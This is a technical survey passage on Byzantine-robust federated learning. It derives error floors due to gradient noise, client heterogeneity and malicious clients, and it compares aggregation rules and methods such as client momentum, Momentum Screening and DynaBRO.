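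Averaging before filtering matters because, if a server filters raw gradients first, the shift passes through the filter and averaging the results does not remove it.

The disadvantage of momentum is that it uses gradients computed on earlier versions of the model. If the model moves quickly, an average over 100 rounds is a poor estimate of the current gradient. The proof therefore ties the step size to the momentum by setting $1-\beta=8L\eta$. At $\beta=0.99$ the step size is $1/(800L)$, a hundredth of the largest step the theorem allows.

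The proof follows the gap between a momentum and the true gradient. In each round the old gap shrinks slightly, the movement of the model adds some staleness, and the new gradient adds noise of variance at most $(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2$. In the long run these balance with a noise variance of order $(1-\beta)\sigma^2$. The robust rule adds an error of at most $\kappa$ times the spread of the momenta, which is of the same order in $1-\beta$. For a run of $T$ rounds, the theorem chooses $\eta$, and with it $1-\beta$, proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so both errors vanish as $T$ grows. For a rule whose squared error is of order $\delta$ times the spread, and leaving out $L$ and the initial loss, the result is

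$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x_{t-1})\|^2\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)}.$$

There is no floor, but the attackers still slow training down. With 100 clients and $\delta=0.1$, the bracket is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so reaching the same bound takes 11 times as many rounds as without attackers. With 1,000 clients it takes about 100 times as many, because the honest case speeds up with more clients and the attacked case hardly does. (A corrected form, recursive momentum, has a faster rate.)

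The floor disappears only if $\beta$ moves closer to 1 as the planned run gets longer. Experiments usually fix $\beta$ at a value such as 0.9 or 0.99, which leaves a floor of order $\kappa(1-\beta)\sigma^2$, though this may be small enough to ignore.

### The error floor with and without momentum

When clients also hold different data, momentum removes only the noise part of the floor. A rough calculation shows what to expect without it. By the definition of $\kappa$, the squared error of the aggregate is at most $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest gradients, which is at most $\sigma^2+\zeta^2+B^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. Training can stall once this error is as large as the squared gradient itself. Setting the two equal and solving gives

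$$\|\nabla f(x)\|^2=\frac{\kappa\,(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

Ruan and colleagues prove that this is the right order of magnitude. With $\Delta_0$ for the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, their bounds on the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds are, up to constants:

- without momentum, $\displaystyle \frac{1}{1-\kappa B^2}\left(\kappa\sigma^2+\kappa\zeta^2+\frac{\sigma^2+\Delta_0}{\sqrt T}\right)$;
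- with client momentum, $\displaystyle \frac{1}{1-\kappa B^2}\left(\kappa\zeta^2+\frac{\sigma^2+\kappa\sigma^2+\Delta_0}{\sqrt T}\right)$.

Momentum leaves the rate at $1/\sqrt T$. It moves the filter's share of the noise from the floor into the term that shrinks with $T$, and leaves the heterogeneity term as it was. (One summary formula in the paper has the symbols for $\zeta$ and $B$ exchanged, but the corollary behind it has them in the right places.)

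If $\kappa=0.1$ and $B^2=2$, then $\kappa/(1-\kappa B^2)=0.125$. With noise 0.9 and heterogeneity 0.1, the floor is of order 0.125 without momentum and 0.0125 with it. With noise 0.1 and heterogeneity 0.9, momentum lowers the floor only from 0.125 to 0.1125. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the transient term shrinks faster, as $1/T$, and the floor in the loss is the same expression divided by $\mu$.

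Ruan and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\kappa\sigma^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ for training without momentum. They construct an aggregation rule that makes an error within the limit set by $\kappa$ in every round, and these errors build up into a steady drift. This proves that some rule with coefficient $\kappa$ has this floor, but not that the trimmed mean or Krum has it. The 2021 theorem applies to every permutation-invariant method, but its floor is only of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ in the loss.

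The gap between these statements can be wide. At $\delta=0.1$, the known bound on Krum's coefficient is 6.75, or 67 times $\delta$, and Krum's true noise floor could be anywhere between the levels these two values give. The trimmed mean has a bound of 0.84, so its range is much narrower. Ruan and colleagues present their result as the more precise one when $\kappa$ is much larger than $\delta$. That is true of the class of all rules with a given $\kappa$, but for any particular rule, the gap between $\kappa$ and $\delta$ may reflect the limits of the analysis as much as the rule's behavior.

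### The price in gradients

Removing the noise floor takes extra computation, and Shi and colleagues prove how much is unavoidable. They count queries, where one query means that every honest client computes one stochastic gradient. The goal is a gradient whose length (not squared) exceeds the heterogeneity floor by at most $\varepsilon$. For strongly convex problems, the number of queries must be at least of order

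$$\frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\delta)\,n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

plus a term that does not depend on the noise. The $1/n$ term is the usual cost of noisy training, which falls as more clients join. The $\kappa$ term does not fall. With $\sigma^2=1$, $\kappa=0.125$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two terms are 1,250 and 111 for 100 clients, and 1,250 and 11 for 1,000 clients.

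A one-dimensional problem with initial gradient $2\varepsilon$ shows why. Suppose each client averages $m$ gradients before reporting, so the spread is about $\sigma^2/m$. A rule with coefficient $\kappa$ may then return 0, leaving the model unchanged, if its squared error $(2\varepsilon)^2$ is at most $\kappa\sigma^2/m$. To rule this out, $m$ must exceed $\kappa\sigma^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$. Adding clients does not help, because it does not change the spread.

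For non-convex problems, robustness requires on the order of $L\Delta_0\kappa\sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$ queries. The proof uses a function with a chain of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ coordinates, which a method can discover only one after another, and each discovery takes about $\kappa\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries. Client momentum is close to this limit, since solving its convergence rate for $T$ gives the same leading order.

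For strongly convex problems, Shi and colleagues designed a method called Byrd-reNester. It combines Nesterov's acceleration, a standard way of speeding up gradient descent, with batches that double in size from one stage to the next. Small batches suffice early on, when gradients are large and noise does little harm. Each stage takes about twice as much computation as the one before, so the last few account for most of the total. A fixed batch size would increase the total by a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The method matches the lower bound in its dependence on $\kappa$, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$, but its noise term carries an extra factor of $(L/\mu)^{3/2}$, which is large for badly conditioned problems. A version for non-convex problems solves a series of strongly convex ones and matches the non-convex lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

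These query counts apply to the worst rule with a given $\kappa$. Shi and colleagues contrast them with an older lower bound by Alistarh and colleagues, of order $\delta^2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, which holds for the best rule when the stochastic gradients are bounded. With $\delta=0.1$ and the other numbers as before, the older bound gives 100 queries instead of 1,250. The difference comes largely from rare, large values. If no honest gradient is more than $V$ from the true one, the server can discard everything further out, and the malicious share $\delta$ can then move the average by about $\delta V$, for a squared error of $\delta^2V^2$. If only the variance is bounded, a rare value such as the 10/3 above may be honest and may account for the whole mean, so the server cannot safely discard it.

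Dorfman and colleagues give a rule that exploits bounded noise. The server finds an update that has more than half of all updates within a set radius, then averages every update within twice that radius. The rule does not satisfy the definition of $\kappa$, but it reaches the better order $\delta^2$. The server must know $V$ to set the radius.

### Larger batches

The simplest way to make updates less noisy is to have each client average more gradients in each round. Averaging $m$ gradients lowers the noise floor by a factor of $m$. This requires no memory of earlier rounds, and the 2021 theorem still holds, with $\sigma^2/m$ in place of $\sigma^2$.

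Dorfman and colleagues dismiss this as extremely inefficient. By their calculation, a run of $T$ rounds needs batches of order $T$, and so $T^2$ gradients per client. But this keeps the number of rounds at what noisy training requires. When batches are large enough to make the gradients nearly exact, the server can take longer steps and stop sooner. With a constant step size of order $1/L$ and identical data, the bound of Ruan and colleagues without momentum becomes, up to constants,

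$$\frac{L\Delta_0}{T}+\left(\kappa+\frac1n\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

Bringing this down to $\varepsilon^2$ takes about $L\Delta_0/\varepsilon^2$ rounds with batches of about $(\kappa+1/n)\,\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$. Multiplying the two again gives the lower bound of Shi and colleagues for non-convex problems. Large batches therefore need not use more gradients in total than momentum, and they take far fewer rounds of communication.

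The two also combine. Yang, Shi and Li (2024), in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how large the batches should be when clients already use momentum and the total number of gradients is fixed. Larger batches then mean fewer updates to the model. Let $C$ be the number of gradients that all honest clients together compute, and let $c$ be a constant of the aggregation rule, whose squared error is at most $c\delta$ times the mean squared distance between honest updates. The batch size that minimises the convergence bound is

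$$m^*=\left(\frac{3\,c\delta\,(1+c\delta n)\,\sigma^4\,C}{16\,L^2\Delta_0^2\,n^2\,(1-\delta)}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The best batch size grows with the fraction $\delta$ of malicious clients. When $c\delta n$ is large, going from one malicious client in ten to one in five raises the best batch size by about 65%. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise multiplies the best batch size by 2.5, and a budget eight times as large doubles it. The formula gives zero for $\delta=0$, but Yang and colleagues say this is not a recommendation. Tiny batches waste hardware and communication, and without attackers the choice is a trade-off between accuracy and running time.

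On a large budget, however, the best batch size improves the bound only by a constant factor compared with a fixed batch size, and does not change its rate. One term in the bound, of order $C^{-1/2}$, is the same for every batch size. A fixed batch size adds a second term that shrinks at the same rate and is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$. With the best batch size, which grows with the budget, everything that depends on $m$ shrinks faster, as $C^{-2/3}$. The analysis assumes identical data and minimises an upper bound, so the batch size it selects may not minimise the true error. Yang and colleagues then propose a variant in which the server divides the aggregate by its length, so that every step has a set size. The best batch size for that variant also grows with $\delta$, but no longer depends on the budget.

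Even a client that uses all its data in every round may not reach $\sigma^2=0$. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that image training usually alters the images at random, such as by cropping, and that this randomness remains in a full batch.

### When the malicious clients change

If attackers can take over different clients in every round, the floor of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ applies to every method, because the attackers can make each client's entire history look as it would in the proof's all-honest case.

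Attackers can defeat momentum with much less switching. At $\beta=0.99$, a client's momentum still carries 37% of its old value after 100 rounds. If attackers take over one group of clients after another, each group keeps sending the poison left in its momentum after it becomes honest again. Dorfman and colleagues construct such an attack, which pushes all the momenta in the same direction while switching clients in only about $\sqrt T$ of $T$ rounds. A $\beta$ closer to 1 removes more noise but also keeps the poison for longer. In their tests, $\beta=0.99$ failed when the malicious set changed every 100 rounds, which is about the length of the momentum's averaging window.

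Their own method, DynaBRO, does all its averaging within a round. The server draws a random number $J$, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on. Each client computes $2^J$ gradients at the current model. The server applies a robust rule three times: to one gradient per client, to the clients' averages over half of their gradients, and to their averages over all of them. If the results are $a_0$, $a_{J-1}$ and $a_J$, the server moves the model along

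$$a_0+2^J\,(a_J-a_{J-1}).$$

Each difference occurs with probability $2^{-J}$ and has weight $2^J$, so on average it counts once. The differences then telescope, and the expected result is the same as for a batch of about $T$ gradients. (If $2^J$ exceeds $T$, the server uses $a_0$ alone.) For $T=1{,}024$, this takes an average of about ten gradients per client and round instead of 1,024, but it increases the variance by a factor of order $\log T$.

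Switches between rounds do not harm this method, but a client that turns malicious halfway through a round can still corrupt the method's averages. The server therefore drops the correction whenever $a_J$ and $a_{J-1}$ differ by more than noise from honest clients could cause. With this check, the method keeps its usual rate for up to about $\sqrt{T/\kappa}$ rounds with such switches, ignoring logarithmic factors. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to the number of such rounds. The proof assumes that the noise is bounded. Dorfman and colleagues say that applying the method directly to clients with different data gives suboptimal bounds, and they leave open whether a similar check could make momentum withstand switching.

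### Heavy-tailed noise

All the bounds in terms of $\sigma^2$ are vacuous if the variance is infinite, which can happen even when the noise looks ordinary most of the time. The density $3x^{-4}$ for $x\ge1$, used earlier to show the median's bias, has a variance of 0.75. The density $1.5\,x^{-2.5}$ on the same range has a heavier tail, with a mean of 3 but infinite variance. Averaging 100 draws from it still helps, but the average is only about 4.6 times as accurate as a single draw, compared with 10 times for noise of finite variance.

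Tao, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails* that heavy-tailed noise is common in federated learning, especially when clients hold different data. They point out that robust rules are designed to handle a minority of bad updates, whereas heavy-tailed noise affects every client. In their tests, existing methods with momentum and nearest-neighbor mixing lost 7 to 10 points of accuracy under this noise.

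Their remedy adds two steps to client momentum. Each client shortens any gradient longer than a threshold before adding it to its momentum, and the server divides the aggregate by its length, so that one extreme value cannot cause a huge step. Shortening introduces bias, because rare large gradients may contribute much of the mean. The proof therefore uses a threshold that increases as the run gets longer.

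Convergence returns, but more slowly. Let $h$, between 1 and 2, be the highest power of the noise whose average is finite, with $h=2$ for finite variance. Up to logarithms, the part of the gradient's length that training can remove shrinks as

$$T^{-(h-1)/(3h-2)}.$$

Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds for $h=2$, 32 times as many for $h=1.5$, and 256 times as many for $h=1.2$. The part due to heterogeneity, of order $\sqrt\kappa\,\zeta$ in the gradient norm, remains for every $h$. The theory of variance reduction under such noise is still at an early stage, even without attackers. *Tight Lower Bounds and Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2025) proves lower bounds and gives methods that match them, but assumes no attackers.

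## Proofs on client heterogeneity: the floor that no amount of training removes

Suppose every client computes its full gradient, so that $\sigma^2=0$ and honest updates differ only because the clients hold different data. Ten clients train a model with one parameter, $x$. Nine have gradient $x$, so $x=0$ minimises their loss, and the tenth has gradient $x-10$. The server is told that at most one client is malicious.

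- If all ten are honest, the average gradient is $x-1$ and the best model is 1. Nine clients are 1 away from the average gradient and one is 9 away, so $\zeta^2=(9\cdot1+81)/10=9$.
- If the tenth client is malicious and has made up its data, the honest average gradient is $x$ and the best model is 0.

In every round, the server receives the same ten messages in both cases, whatever model it sends out, so it ends with the same $x$. The squared gradient of the honest objective is $(x-1)^2$ in the first case and $x^2$ in the second. At $x=\tfrac12$ both are 0.25, and any other $x$ makes one of them larger. Choosing $x$ at random does not help, because the mean of the two squared gradients is at least 0.25 for every $x$.

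The same calculation works for any share $\delta$. If the unusual clients' gradients differ from the rest by $a$, the two best models have average gradients that differ by $\delta a$, and the heterogeneity in the all-honest case is $\zeta^2=\delta(1-\delta)a^2$. The server's error in the worse case is then at least

$$\left(\frac{\delta a}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)},$$

which gives 0.25 for $\delta=0.1$ and $\zeta^2=9$.

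Karimireddy and colleagues use this construction in the bucketing paper to prove that every algorithm has a floor of order $\delta\zeta^2$ in the squared gradient, and of order $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$ in the loss, on some smooth and $\mu$-strongly convex problem. Their proof lets the algorithm see every client's complete loss function, so computing more gradients or training longer doesn't lower the floor. The theorem is also broader than the one on noise, which covered only methods that ignore which client sent what and, for a long run, needed dozens of malicious clients. This theorem needs only one malicious client and holds whatever records the server keeps.

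The bound is of the best possible order. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that client momentum with a suitable robust rule reaches a floor of order $\delta\zeta^2$. They point out that an unusual update may come from an honest client whose specialised data is valuable to the model.

### Why memory does not help

Averaging each client's messages over many rounds exposes attackers who hide in noise, but the example above contains no noise. The momentum calculation in the proof of Karimireddy and colleagues shows the difference. Write $\alpha=1-\beta$ for the weight of the newest gradient. Noise adds at most $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ to the variance of a client's momentum in each round, and that variance settles at order $\alpha\sigma^2$. The spread that heterogeneity causes between clients' momenta changes in each round from $h$ to at most

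$$(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\zeta^2,$$

which settles at $\zeta^2$. Heterogeneity enters with a factor $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha^2$. New noise is independent of the noise already in the momentum and partly cancels it, whereas the difference in a client's data pushes its gradient the same way every time. Momentum therefore removes most of the noise and none of the heterogeneity. A better variance-reduction method would only bring each client's message closer to its full gradient, which is where the example started.

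### The breakdown point

In least-squares regression, the slope of a client's gradient depends on the client's inputs. When the slopes differ between clients, no fixed $\zeta^2$ bounds the spread of their gradients, and the bound must include the growth coefficient $B^2$. This coefficient also limits how many malicious clients any method can withstand. For example, suppose two of 20 clients are malicious. Sixteen clients have data that give no information about $x$, so their gradient is always 0. Two clients have gradient $x$, and the last two have gradient $x-100$. One of these two pairs is malicious, but the server cannot determine which, because only two of the 18 honest clients have data that bear on $x$ and there are as many malicious clients. The right answer is 0 if the last pair is malicious and 100 if the other pair is, so any $x$ is at least 50 away from it in one of the two cases.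 Replacing 100 with 1,000 raises this distance to 500, so the error has no finite bound, even though only a tenth of the clients are malicious.

The heterogeneity constant $\zeta^2$ is zero in this example. If the pair with gradient $x$ is honest, the average honest gradient is $x/9$ and the spread is $\tfrac19\cdot\tfrac89\,x^2$, which is eight times the squared average. Hence $B^2=8$, and $1/(2+B^2)=0.1$ is exactly the malicious share. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove this limit in general. No method can guarantee any finite error unless

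$$\delta<\frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

a threshold they call the breakdown point. For $B^2=0$ it is the familiar one half. Below the breakdown point, every method still has a worst-case squared gradient of at least

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{b}{n-(2+B^2)\,b}\;\zeta^2 .$$

The proof modifies the 20-client example by giving the large middle group a slight preference for $x=0$ instead of none. The weaker that preference, the more the outcome depends on two small groups of equal size.

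Different pairs of $B^2$ and $\zeta^2$ can describe the same training problem. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that one can lower $B^2$ by raising $\zeta^2$, as long as the model stays within a bounded region. For example, two clients with gradients $x$ and $3x$ can be described by $\zeta^2=0$ and $B^2=\tfrac14$ or, if $x$ stays between −10 and 10, by $\zeta^2=100$ and $B^2=0$. A problem beyond the breakdown point for one pair may therefore have a finite, though perhaps large, error bound under another.

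For convex client losses there is a general formula. If each client's loss is at most $L_{\max}$-smooth and the honest objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant $\mu$, then Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues show that one may take

$$\zeta^2=\frac{2}{n-b}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|\nabla f_i(x^*)\|^2,\qquad B^2=\frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu}-1,$$

where $x^*$ is the best model. The value of $\zeta^2$ is at most twice what it has to be, since at $x^*$ the spread of the gradients is half of it. The value of $B^2$ can be far too high. For the clients A, B and C of the earlier toy example it gives 1, when 0 would do. For a badly conditioned problem with $L_{\max}/\mu=100$ it gives 199, and a guarantee based on it would cover fewer than one malicious client in 200.

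Robust rules fail well before the malicious share reaches one half. In an experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning*, ten honest clients, each with images of a single digit, trained a simple classifier while one to nine malicious clients sent reversed gradients. The server used nearest-neighbor mixing followed by Krum, the trimmed mean or one of the two medians, and all four combinations stopped converging once the malicious share passed one quarter. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to $B^2=2$. But the failure of four rules does not show that every method would fail there, because each rule has its own threshold, usually lower than the breakdown point.

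### The floor for a given rule

For gradient descent with full gradients and a rule with robustness coefficient $\kappa$, the floor follows in a few lines. Let $R_t$ be the aggregate in round $t$. With step size $1/L$, smoothness gives

$$f(x_{t+1})\le f(x_t)-\frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2+\frac{1}{2L}\|R_t-\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 .$$

The last term is the aggregation error, which is at most $\kappa$ times the spread, or $\kappa\zeta^2+\kappa B^2\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2$. Summing over $T$ rounds and collecting the gradient terms on the left gives the theorem in *Robust Distributed Learning*:

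$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\kappa\,\zeta^2}{1-\kappa B^2}+\frac{2L\Delta_0}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T}.$$

It requires $\kappa B^2<1$. Otherwise the aggregation error may be as large as the gradient itself, however far the model is from the optimum.

The lowest possible coefficient is $\kappa=b/(n-2b)$. Putting this into the first term gives

$$\frac{\kappa\,\zeta^2}{1-\kappa B^2}=\frac{b}{n-(2+B^2)\,b}\;\zeta^2,$$

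and the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ becomes $\delta<1/(2+B^2)$. This is the lower bound again, apart from the factor of one quarter. For 20 clients, two of them malicious, and $\zeta^2=1$:

| $B^2$ | Floor guaranteed with the best possible κ | Lower bound for every method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | none | unbounded |

The opening example shows where the factor of four comes from. The median matches the nine clients, so its error is 0 if the tenth is malicious and 1 if the tenth is honest. Choosing $x=\tfrac12$ instead gives an error of 0.25 in both cases.

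No rule is known to reach $\kappa=b/(n-2b)$, and the guarantees for existing rules cover a much narrower range than that value would allow. With two malicious clients in 20, the trimmed mean's bound is $\kappa\le0.84$, which gives a guarantee only for $B^2$ up to about 1.2. At $B^2=4$ the breakdown point is 16.7%, but the trimmed mean has a guarantee only up to a malicious share of about 3.7%. Nearest-neighbor mixing brings the floor to the best possible order, as Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues note, but its breakdown point is still below the optimal one.

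Results in practice can be better than these guarantees. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues also trained a linear regression with seven honest clients, each holding a single data point, and three malicious ones. Mixing with the trimmed mean succeeded against four attacks. They say the growth condition explains this success and a fixed $\zeta^2$ cannot. The growth condition does apply to this problem, but the known values do not satisfy $\kappa B^2<1$. For three malicious clients in ten, the bound on $\kappa$ after mixing is above 3.4, and their formula for $B^2$ never gives less than 1.

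Heterogeneity also slows training. The factor $1-\kappa B^2$ divides the transient term as well, so with $\kappa=0.125$ and $B^2=4$ the theorem requires twice as many rounds. Whether every robust method must slow down this way is an open question.

### Every method or the worst rule

The bound of order $\delta\zeta^2$ holds for every method. Shi and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues prove larger floors, but, as with their results on noise, only for the worst rule with a given $\kappa$. Shi and colleagues construct two problems with different best models and a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ that returns the same vector in both, which gives a squared gradient of order $\kappa\zeta^2$. Ruan and colleagues extend this to the growth condition and obtain order $\kappa\zeta^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, with or without momentum. So nobody can prove a better floor from $\kappa$ alone, although a particular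 rule may do better than the worst rule with the same coefficient.

Suppose half of the honest clients send −1 and half send +1. Their average is 0 and their spread is 1. A rule with $\kappa=4$ may return 2, which is further from 0 than any value an honest client sent. The median never returns such a value while honest clients are in the majority.

For the coordinate-wise median, the true floor can be found almost exactly. Take 101 clients, where 50 have gradient $x-1$, 50 have gradient $x+1$, and one malicious client sends $x+1$. The honest average is $x$ and $\zeta^2=1$. The median is $x+1$, so training settles at $x=-1$, where the squared gradient is 1. The bound $\kappa\le n/(n-2b)$ from the Chebyshev argument limits the median's floor to at most $1.02\,\zeta^2$ when $B^2=0$, while the bound on $\kappa$ that Shi and colleagues list would allow about $4.1\,\zeta^2$.

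With one malicious client in 101, the lower bound for every method is $0.0025\,\zeta^2$, about 400 times lower than the median's floor. The median's error here is avoidable. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and returns $x+\tfrac1{99}$, so training settles at a squared gradient of about 0.0001. When attackers are rare, the choice of rule therefore affects the error far more than the universal limit does.

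### When no honest client is an outlier

The opening example needs an honest client that is very different from the rest. If the server could be sure that no such client exists, it could reject the tenth update. Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, make this assumption precise. They bound the largest distance instead of the mean squared distance:

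$$\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2\le\zeta_{\max}^2\quad\text{for every honest client } i \text{ and every } x.$$

Their method, Momentum Screening, works as follows:

1. Each client sends its momentum.
2. The server keeps a client's momentum if at least half of all the momenta, counting itself, lie within a radius $\tau$ of it.
3. The server averages the momenta it has kept and takes a step.

If $\tau$ is at least the largest distance between two honest momenta, every honest client passes. A malicious client that passes must have an honest neighbour within $\tau$, because fewer than half of the clients are malicious. That neighbour is within $\tau$ of the honest average, so the malicious momentum is within $2\tau$ of it. At most a share $\delta$ of the momenta in the final average are malicious, so they can move it by at most $2\delta\tau$, a squared error of $4\delta^2\tau^2$. Once momentum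 has removed most of the noise, a $\tau$ of order $\zeta_{\max}$ is enough, and the floor is of order $\delta^2\zeta_{\max}^2$. Murata and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order under their assumption.

A floor of order $\delta^2$ seems to contradict the lower bound of order $\delta$, but the two concern different sets of problems. In the opening example the tenth client is 9 away from the average, so $\zeta_{\max}^2=81$ while $\zeta^2=9$. Then $\delta^2\zeta_{\max}^2=0.81$ and $\delta\zeta^2=0.9$, which is nearly the same. The worst case for the mean puts all the heterogeneity into a share $\delta$ of the clients, and this makes the largest distance as bad as it can usefully be. When the heterogeneity is spread evenly, as with clients at −1 and +1, $\zeta_{\max}^2$ equals $\zeta^2$ and the new floor is lower by a factor of order $\delta$. (The rule of Dorfman and colleagues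 gains from bounded noise in the same way.)

Ignoring constants, Momentum Screening has the lower floor when $\delta\le(\zeta/\zeta_{\max})^2$. Murata and colleagues measured $\zeta_{\max}/\zeta$ at roughly 1 to 3 for several neural networks, on two unevenly divided image datasets and a realistic federated dataset. At a ratio of 3, the method has an advantage only if fewer than one client in nine is malicious. With constants included, it guarantees an error of at most $16\delta^2\zeta_{\max}^2$ in one round, because two honest gradients can be $2\zeta_{\max}$ apart. For evenly spread heterogeneity, this bound is $0.16\,\zeta^2$ at $\delta=0.1$ and $0.0016\,\zeta^2$ at $\delta=0.01$, compared with $0.84\,\zeta^2$ and $0.06\,\zeta^2$ for the trimmed mean.

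In the main experiment by Murata and colleagues, 17 honest and three malicious clients trained on image data, half of it divided evenly and half sorted by label. For VGG11, a mid-sized image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the lowest accuracy over five attacks was 82.8% with Momentum Screening, 40.6% with Krum, 22.7% with centered clipping, and about 20% with either median. Krum and the medians scored this low even with bucketing. The comparison somewhat favours Momentum Screening, because its screening radius was chosen separately for each model and dataset, while centered clipping ran with a radius recommended in earlier work.

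The server does not need to know how many clients are malicious, which is unusual for a method with such guarantees, but it needs a radius that suits $\zeta_{\max}$. The server discards honest clients with rare data if the radius is too small, and attackers can do more damage if it is too large. Murata and colleagues give the example of 19 clients with random samples of CIFAR-10 and a twentieth with images of only one class. In this case $\zeta_{\max}$ is far above $\zeta$, and they concede that centered clipping may do better. They also leave open how the method would work with several local steps per round, which could drive honest updates further apart.

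### Making honest clients agree

All the floors above are proportional to some measure of heterogeneity, so lowering that measure lowers the floor. A model large enough to fit every honest client's data at once does this. All honest gradients are then zero at the same $x$, which Karimireddy and colleagues express as the growth condition with $\zeta^2=0$. Honest gradients become more alike as training proceeds, so attackers can do less and less damage. The aggregation rule has to adapt to the shrinking spread automatically, which the median does but centered clipping with a fixed radius does not. Under these conditions, Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point with no floor, at the same rate as for identical data.

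The theorem requires $B^2<1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant of the aggregation rule. If $c=1$ and a tenth of the clients are malicious, $B^2$ must be below 0.17. Most of this strictness comes from the proof, because the breakdown point for the same fraction of malicious clients allows $B^2$ up to 8. Some limit on $B^2$ is still unavoidable, because in the example with 16 indifferent clients, the attackers succeed even though all the honest clients share a minimiser.

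Karimireddy and colleagues regard a shared minimiser as typical of modern deep learning. A shared minimiser can exist only if the honest clients do not contradict one another. If two people finish the same sentence differently and the model has no other information about them, it cannot match both, however many parameters it has. The theorem also concerns only the gradient of the training loss. A large model usually has many minimisers, and attackers may still influence which one training reaches, and so how well the model does on new data.

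A second approach leaves the model alone and asks where $B^2$ comes from. In their analysis of federated regression, Toso and colleagues let each honest client $i$ have a true parameter $\theta_i^*$ and draw $m$ fresh samples per round. The gradient of client $i$ is, apart from label noise, $2(\theta-\theta_i^*)\hat\Sigma_i$, where $\hat\Sigma_i$ is the average of $XX^\top$ over the client's inputs $X$ in that round. Toso and colleagues assume that the true value of this matrix is the identity for every client. The gradients then have the same slope apart from sampling error, and the part of the spread that grows with the distance from the optimum is of order $1/m$. In other words, $B^2$ shrinks as batches grow, and a server with a mediocre rule can satisfy $\kappa B^2<1$ by asking for more data instead of finding a better rule. After many rounds, the floor is of order

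$$\left(\kappa+\frac{1}{m(n-b)}\right)\Gamma+\left(\kappa+\frac1{n-b}\right)\frac{s^2}{m},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{1}{(n-b)^2}\sum_{i,j\in\mathcal H}\|\theta_i^*-\theta_j^*\|^2,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the label noise and the formula leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on the dimension and the size of the inputs. Larger batches remove everything except $\kappa\,\Gamma$, the part due to real differences between the clients. The floor of order $\delta\zeta^2$ is therefore still there, and what improves is the condition for having a guarantee at all.

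The result depends heavily on the assumption about the inputs. In the breakdown example, some clients' data contain no information about a parameter, and for such a client the true matrix is zero, not the identity. If the true matrices differ, so do the slopes, and no batch size removes the difference. Toso and colleagues note that clients can transform their inputs to meet the assumption, but only if they know the true matrix and it is invertible. The theorem also needs the number of samples, $m$, to be at least of order $(R^2+1)^2$, where $R$ bounds the length of an input. With $d$ input variables and an identity matrix, the mean squared length is $d$, so $R^2$ is at least $d$ and $m$ must be of order $d^2$ or more. For 100 variables, each client would need 10,000 or more new samples in every round, which a phone is unlikely to have.

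What remains, $\kappa\,\Gamma$, comes from forcing one model on clients that need different ones. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, give up that requirement. They split the model into a shared part, which turns inputs into useful features, and a private linear part, called a head, which turns the features into predictions. In each round:

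1. Every client fits its head to one batch of its data, using the current shared part.
2. On a second, independent batch, it computes the gradient for the shared part and updates a momentum.
3. The server applies a robust rule to these momenta and updates the shared part. The heads never leave the clients.

A simpler regression shows why this helps. Suppose the honest clients' data follow $y=2u+1$, $y=2u+4$ and $y=2u+7$. With one common line, the clients agree on the slope but disagree on the intercept, and an attacker can pass off a malicious update as part of that disagreement. If each client keeps its own intercept and the server aggregates only the slope, then at slope 2 every honest client fits its data and has gradient zero. The honest clients now share a minimiser for the slope, without a larger model.

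In the general setting, Toso and colleagues prove that honest gradients for the shared part differ only because that part is not yet right and because samples are finite. After many rounds the remaining error is of order

$$\kappa\, s^2\left(\frac{d_{\text{shared}}}{m\,(n-b)}+\frac{d_{\text{head}}}{m}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{shared}}$ and $d_{\text{head}}$ are the numbers of parameters in the two parts. It contains no term for differences between the clients' true heads, and it vanishes as the batches grow.

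This result requires one shared part that suits every honest client exactly when combined with that client's own head. If the true slope of one client's line were 3, the clients would disagree about the slope and the floor would return. Clients must also fit their heads exactly in each round, and the effect of imperfect heads is left for future work. The honest clients must be diverse enough that their heads together determine every direction of the shared part. Finally, $\kappa$ must stay below a fixed limit, because the honest gradients still differ in proportion to the error in the shared part, and this difference acts like a growth coefficient.

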